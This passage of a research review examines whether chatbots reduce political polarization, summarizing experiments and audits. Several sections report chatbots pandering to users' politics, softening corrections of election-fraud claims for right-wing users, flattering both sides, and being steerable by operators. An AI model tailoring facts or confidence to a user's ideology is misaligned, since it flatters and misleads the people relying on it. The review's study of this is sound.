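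Asking people to argue the opposing case worked less well. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, randomly assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on an issue. Most argued with GPT-5.1, which played an outspoken acquaintance at a party and opposed the participant's assigned position. The other 58 each wrote an essay alone.

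The researchers expected devil's advocates to become less polarized, because earlier work suggests that people find their own arguments especially persuasive. Instead, people who defended their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side than devil's advocates did. They had heard the chatbot make the opposing case, while the devil's advocates had heard it defend what they already believed. People who defended their own view to the chatbot also moved 0.43 standard deviations further than people who defended it in an essay. Devil's advocates who used the chatbot moved no further than those who wrote an essay, and they understood the other side's perspective less well immediately afterwards.

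### Feelings toward people who disagree

These experiments also measured feelings, but mostly toward people who disagree on the issue under discussion rather than toward the other party. Such feelings are close to affective polarization but not the same, because a Democrat may dislike opponents of gun control without disliking Republicans in general.

In Walter's Ukraine experiment, participants who talked to the depolarizing chatbot said they understood their opponents better, but it did not make them like their opponents more or see them as more morally similar. On immigration, the chatbot raised participants' agreement that their opponents shared their moral values by 2.9 points out of 100, but any increase in warmth was too small to be conclusive. When participants could divide a dollar with someone from the other side, they gave away 20 to 25 cents on average whether they had talked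 to the chatbot, talked to a person or read the text.

The chatbot's manner affected feelings more than issue positions. Besides the blunt version, Hruschka and Appel tested one that acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its claims and asked questions. On a scale from cold to warm, this version made people feel warmer toward those who disagreed with them, by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the firefighter conversation and 0.55 compared with the blunt chatbot. The blunt chatbot moderated people's positions but apparently made them colder toward opponents. In the first experiment, a third version that was receptive but did not ask the extra questions improved feelings no more than the control conversation did.

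People who had talked to the version that listened were also more willing to talk with a human opponent than people who had talked to the blunt one. The 2024 conspiracy experiment, by contrast, had made participants more willing to argue with conspiracy believers. Hruschka and Appel took all their measurements right after the conversation, so their experiments don't show whether the warmth lasted.

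In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, defending one's own view against the chatbot narrowed the gap between how people judged those who agreed with them and those who disagreed. The reduction was 0.21 standard deviations larger than after playing devil's advocate. The advantage over writing an essay was uncertain, and across all versions of the task, the chatbot was no better than an essay at improving feelings toward opponents. The improvement was gone by the start of a second session two weeks later. Because that session covered a new issue, the result shows that the warmth did not carry over to opponents in general, but it does not show whether people had cooled toward their original opponents.

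One measure, support for democratic norms, worsened. It fell by 0.35 standard deviations among people who defended their view against the chatbot, relative to those who defended it in an essay. The measure was better at detecting declines than improvements because 44% of participants gave the highest possible score beforehand. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that warmer feelings bring stronger support for democracy.

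### Chatbots that pose as partisans

The trials that measured feelings toward the other party used chatbots that posed as partisans. They are therefore less direct evidence about a shared chatbot, which would presumably speak to members of both parties as a neutral source.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly varied which party the chatbot claimed to represent and whether it agreed with the participant. They expected polarization to fall most when the chatbot's opinion was unexpected for its claimed party, as when a "Republican" chatbot agreed with a Democrat about tariffs. They measured affective polarization as participants' warmth toward their own party minus their warmth toward the other, each on a 0–100 scale.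 The difference averaged 47.5 before the conversations.

Talking to an agreeable opponent reduced the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party by 5.3 points, compared with talking to an agreeable member of their own party. Most of the change came from greater warmth toward the other party. Talking to a fellow partisan who disagreed reduced the gap by 3.1 points, but mainly by making people cooler toward their own party. Both changes count as affective depolarization, though only the first involves thinking better of opponents. Among Republicans, only the agreeable opponent had a significant effect.

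Kim and colleagues measured how far apart people thought the parties were, which they call perceived issue polarization. It fell by 9.6 points after a conversation with an agreeable opponent, but people's own positions did not become more or less extreme. So people can come to see the other side as closer and more likable without changing their minds about policy.

All these reductions are relative to a conversation with an agreeable member of one's own party. No group talked about something nonpolitical, so it is hard to tell how much the unexpected conversations lowered polarization and how much the agreeable one may have raised it. The reductions had disappeared in a follow-up survey at least four weeks later, which 82% of participants answered. Participants were also less satisfied with the unexpected conversations, which suggests that few would seek them out.

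In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots posing as typical members of the other party in five studies with 3,960 partisans. In the conversation studies, participants had to find out how that party thinks about environmental policy or immigration, rather than win an argument. In one study, Democrats who had talked to a Republican chatbot for ten minutes gave Republicans an average warmth rating of 29 out of 100. The average was 17 both for those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot and for those who had played a video game.

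This probably happened because the chatbot corrected false impressions. In a separate study, Democrats thought before the conversation that Republicans opposed environmentally friendly consumption, when the average Republican moderately supported it. Their estimates became more accurate afterward, and the people whose estimates improved most also warmed most toward Republicans. The study had no control group, so the link is only suggestive. But Lira Luttges and colleagues used another model to rate the conversations in their controlled studies, and found that the partisan chatbots differed from the cats-and-dogs chatbot more in how much they contradicted stereotypes than in how friendly they were.

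This is consistent with Hruschka and Appel's finding that manner matters, since both of these chatbots were polite. It suggests that a shared chatbot might reduce dislike by accurately describing what the other party believes, without posing as a member of that party. None of these trials tested that directly.

The chatbots would need to be more accurate, because they were more extreme than the people they represented. On a 1–5 scale of environmental concern, the Republican chatbot scored 3.1 and actual Republicans 3.7, while the Democratic chatbot scored 4.6 and actual Democrats 4.1. An exaggerated chatbot can make someone's beliefs about that party more accurate only if those beliefs were even further from the truth.

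Warmth also faded quickly in a study of 1,104 Democrats. A five-minute conversation raised their warmth toward Republicans by 9.8 points, but a week later the estimated difference was 1.0 point and no longer statistically significant. An analysis better suited to the many very low ratings found that about a fifth of the effect remained. The only effect on issue positions with a clear follow-up, Walter's on Ukraine, was still detectable after a month. Because the studies used different issues, prompts and measures, this is at most a hint that changes in position last longer than changes in feeling.

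A short-lived improvement could still be useful if it led people to talk to real opponents. Lira Luttges and colleagues first showed how much people dislike the idea. Their participants found three minutes of discussing immigration with a real opponent about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about their own death, compared with 5.1 minutes for a chatbot posing as an opponent.

In another study, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talked either to such a chatbot about immigration or to one about cats and dogs. They then chose whether to spend three minutes talking with a real member of the other party or contemplating their own death, and had to do whichever they picked. Among those who had talked to the partisan chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others. Outside the study, people can avoid talking to an opponent by doing something more pleasant than contemplating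 death, so the increase in actual conversations could be much smaller.

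## Whether people in both parties would use and trust the same chatbot

In the experiments so far, researchers usually chose which chatbot each participant used. Outside a study, people choose for themselves, and two people who use the same chatbot may not trust it equally.

Hundreds of millions of people now get political information from AI systems, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information. The share is probably higher now.

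### Perceived slant and the choice of a chatbot

Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Prompting the models to be more neutral produced answers that more users trusted. The agreement between parties is encouraging for a shared chatbot, because if only Republicans had noticed a slant, Democrats might have seen correcting it as a concession to the other side.

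Tests of the models' answers mostly support this impression. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* places every model tested on the Democratic side of American voters, with xAI's Grok the most conservative. Even Grok and Gab's Arya, a chatbot marketed around Christian and conservative values, often gave left-leaning answers in a Washington Post test, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*.

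DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that most people who had read no warning about bias held no strong opinion on whether ChatGPT was biased, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party.

People mostly pick their own side's chatbot when they can choose between two partisan ones. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. When participants could choose, 88.8% of liberals took the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives and about a quarter of moderates took the right-leaning one. Neither chatbot was neutral, so we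 can't tell how many people would have preferred one that searched both kinds of outlet.

On the social network X, users can ask either Grok or the more neutral Perplexity to check a post. Preliminary work that He and colleagues cite suggests that Republicans there tend to pick Grok.

People largely believed chatbots they thought were on the other side politically, so having separate chatbots for each side would matter less. In two experiments with 705 people, He and colleagues measured trust in political headlines before and after a chatbot's fact-check. Trust in false headlines fell whether or not participants thought the chatbot shared their politics. The chatbot's perceived politics mattered only for true headlines from the other side. Trust in those rose less when the chatbot also seemed to come from the other side, and more when it seemed moderate. A neutral chatbot might therefore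 help most with true but unwelcome news. But participants also followed the chatbots when their verdicts were wrong.

### The case that ordinary chatbots pull toward the center

People who use different chatbots could still move closer together in their views if the chatbots gave similar answers. John Burn-Murdoch made a similar argument in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026). He found that Grok guides conversations toward the center-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guide them toward the center-left. All of them nudged hardliners on both sides toward more moderate positions. People who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe in rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, but the chatbots almost never agreed with such claims.

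The users in this analysis were simulated. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times. Half of the simulated users had personas modeled on real Americans' beliefs, and the other half had no political background. Burn-Murdoch used YouGov data on which platforms each party's supporters prefer to help assign users to chatbots.

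The nudge itself came from a formula. James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the analysis writing in UnHerd (2026), describes it as a weighted average:

opinion after = 0.8 × opinion before + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Suppose two users start at 20 and 80 on a 0–100 scale and the chatbot gives both an answer equivalent to 45. They end at 25 and 73, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. If the chatbot instead panders, giving answers equivalent to 35 for the first user and 60 for the second, they end at 23 and 76, and the gap still shrinks to 53. Under this formula, users converge whenever the chatbot's answers are closer together than their initial opinions.

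Burn-Murdoch therefore has evidence about what chatbots answer, but assumes what users do with the answers. Rosen-Birch points out that the study Burn-Murdoch cites in support, the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested models instructed to persuade. It gives no reason to think that an ordinary answer moves everyone a fifth of the way. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. This seems unfair, because Burn-Murdoch reports that the average pull toward the middle persisted when the chatbots knew the user's politics.

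Evidence from real users is less encouraging. In the DeliberationBench experiment, opinions shifted but the parties came no closer together. Burn-Murdoch compared social media posts with chatbot answers, but that comparison doesn't show how either changes the people who read them.

Rival chatbots often agree on plain questions of fact. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested six popular chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time.

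NPR also searched for the same questions on four search engines, and counted a failure when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

The chatbots did much worse on American elections than on stories planted by foreign governments, which are an easier test than disputes between Democrats and Republicans. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a test of four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did almost 52% of Grok's. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while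 Grok's mostly leaned right. Partisans who relied on different chatbots could therefore pick up different errors.

### One product, different answers

Even if both parties used the same chatbot, it might not tell them the same thing. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users played by a DeepSeek model. Each user had one of five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and one of three tones (confrontational, curious or sympathetic). The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times with ChatGPT-4o and repeated the audit with Grok. The simulated users argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their ideology, and ended a conversation when they judged that they had persuaded the chatbot or never would. The researchers then asked the chatbot the same factual questions in every session.

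The abstract of *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts to liberals and conservatives, and recommended different news sources and reading lists to each group. Grok, for example, recommended conservative authors to the most right-wing users over 90% of the time and to the most left-wing users less than 4% of the time.

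The factual answers changed less. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT explicitly said no to the most right-wing users in roughly 60–70% of cases, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. The other answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before noting that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT told almost everyone that vaccines do not do more harm than good, and its answers about the cause of global warming did not vary with ideology. So the chatbot softened a correction more than it changed the facts, but it did so on election fraud, where the parties most need a common answer.

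Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as upper bounds, because the simulated users argued more clearly and consistently than most people do. They also examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 for liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker", to +1 for conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant". A one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's. This shows that some adaptation happens outside the audit, but echoing a user's words can be ordinary politeness and need not change the substance of an answer.

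These results are compatible with Burn-Murdoch's. A chatbot can shift its answers toward each user's views and still be more moderate than those views, like the pandering chatbot in the example above. Whether that brings users' views closer together depends on how they respond to a milder version of their own view. They might move toward it, as the formula assumes, or take it as confirmation that they were right.

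Pandering also varies between products. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* describes 7,500 conversations with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed to the chatbot. The systems differed greatly on contested topics such as abortion and Catalan independence. Claude refused to answer most users but engaged with conservatives more often, without accommodating their views. Behavior also changed between versions of the same system, so the findings on ChatGPT-4o may not hold for its successors. Still, pandering looks widespread. Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian news agency, reports that all 21 models in a study in Brazil adjusted their answers to the user's political stance.

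Users seem to notice how seldom chatbots challenge them. In *Designed to Agree*, Slachmuijlder (2026) reports a Collective Intelligence Project survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries. By respondents' own accounts, conversations with AI were nearly three times less likely than social media to make them doubt their beliefs, and 77% wanted AI to do better at offering alternative views and corrections. Doubt is not always healthy, since a false post can make someone doubt a true belief. But a chatbot that mostly agrees with its users cannot do much debunking, and one that flatters both sides could drive them further apart.

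### Who controls a shared chatbot

Wider trust in a chatbot makes it more tempting to steer. If both parties trusted the same chatbot, whoever set its prompts and post-training could reach people who normally avoid the other side's newspapers and television channels. Those people also have the most room to change their views, since initial opponents shifted most in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Operators can also gain a lot by adjusting a model. In the same experiments, post-training for persuasion made some models up to 51% more persuasive, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*.

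A chatbot can steer users without making false claims. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven leading Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive.

Fear of losing one side's trust should discourage an operator from steering users, at least if people can see the steering. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests how much an operator could lose. They had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the opposing party. The strongest version added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with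 either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to oppose.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no reliable difference between the parties in the warning's effect. Participants who read the warning wrote more and argued back rather than tuning out. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

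The warning of bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, but most of its effect remained. The warning worked without any change in ChatGPT's instructions, so a politician or a competitor could weaken an honest chatbot merely by accusing it of bias. But an operator who steered users as quietly as the conspiracy-promoting chatbot in Costello and colleagues' experiments might lose no trust.

In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and in December Reuters reported that the government would require companies selling AI to it to measure political bias. An opinion article in The New Republic repeats the Brennan Center's objection that the government's standard is so vague that companies will over-comply rather than risk violating it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* agrees that chatbots have historically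 skewed liberal, but argues that making them more conservative to please the administration would also undermine trust.

A company in this position can hardly satisfy everyone. If its chatbot moves to the right, the change may look like an overdue correction to Republicans and surrender to the government to Democrats. A company can also lose trust without changing its chatbot. Left-wing organizers have started a "QuitGPT" campaign, which DiGiuseppe and Robison link to political donations by AI companies and their executives.

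Regular outside testing could make quiet steering easier to detect. Chara Podimata, who co-wrote an MIT study of chatbots' answers about elections, told Fortune (2025) that researchers should repeat such studies at every US election and track how models adjust their answers to different users. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a different approach, a trial app that gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of openly ideological ones. This lets users see and control the slant, but it also makes it easy for each side to go straight to the answer it prefers.

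### Who would start the conversation

These findings don't apply to people who never discuss politics with a chatbot. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues noted that real-world effects may depend on whether people are willing to have long, effortful political conversations. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had similar doubts about committed conspiracy believers.

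The 77% who want more correction from AI suggest some demand, but people who want to be challenged in principle don't always enjoy it. Kim and colleagues' participants, for instance, were less satisfied with the conversations that defied their expectations.

Fact-checks on social media take less effort. Someone already arguing on X can call in a chatbot with one short message, and the other side can read its reply without having sought it out. He et al. cite preliminary evidence that demand for these fact-checks is growing in both parties. But they still depend on people who care enough to argue, and many don't. In the AI Security Institute's survey, about two thirds of chatbot users had not used one for political information, even during a general election.
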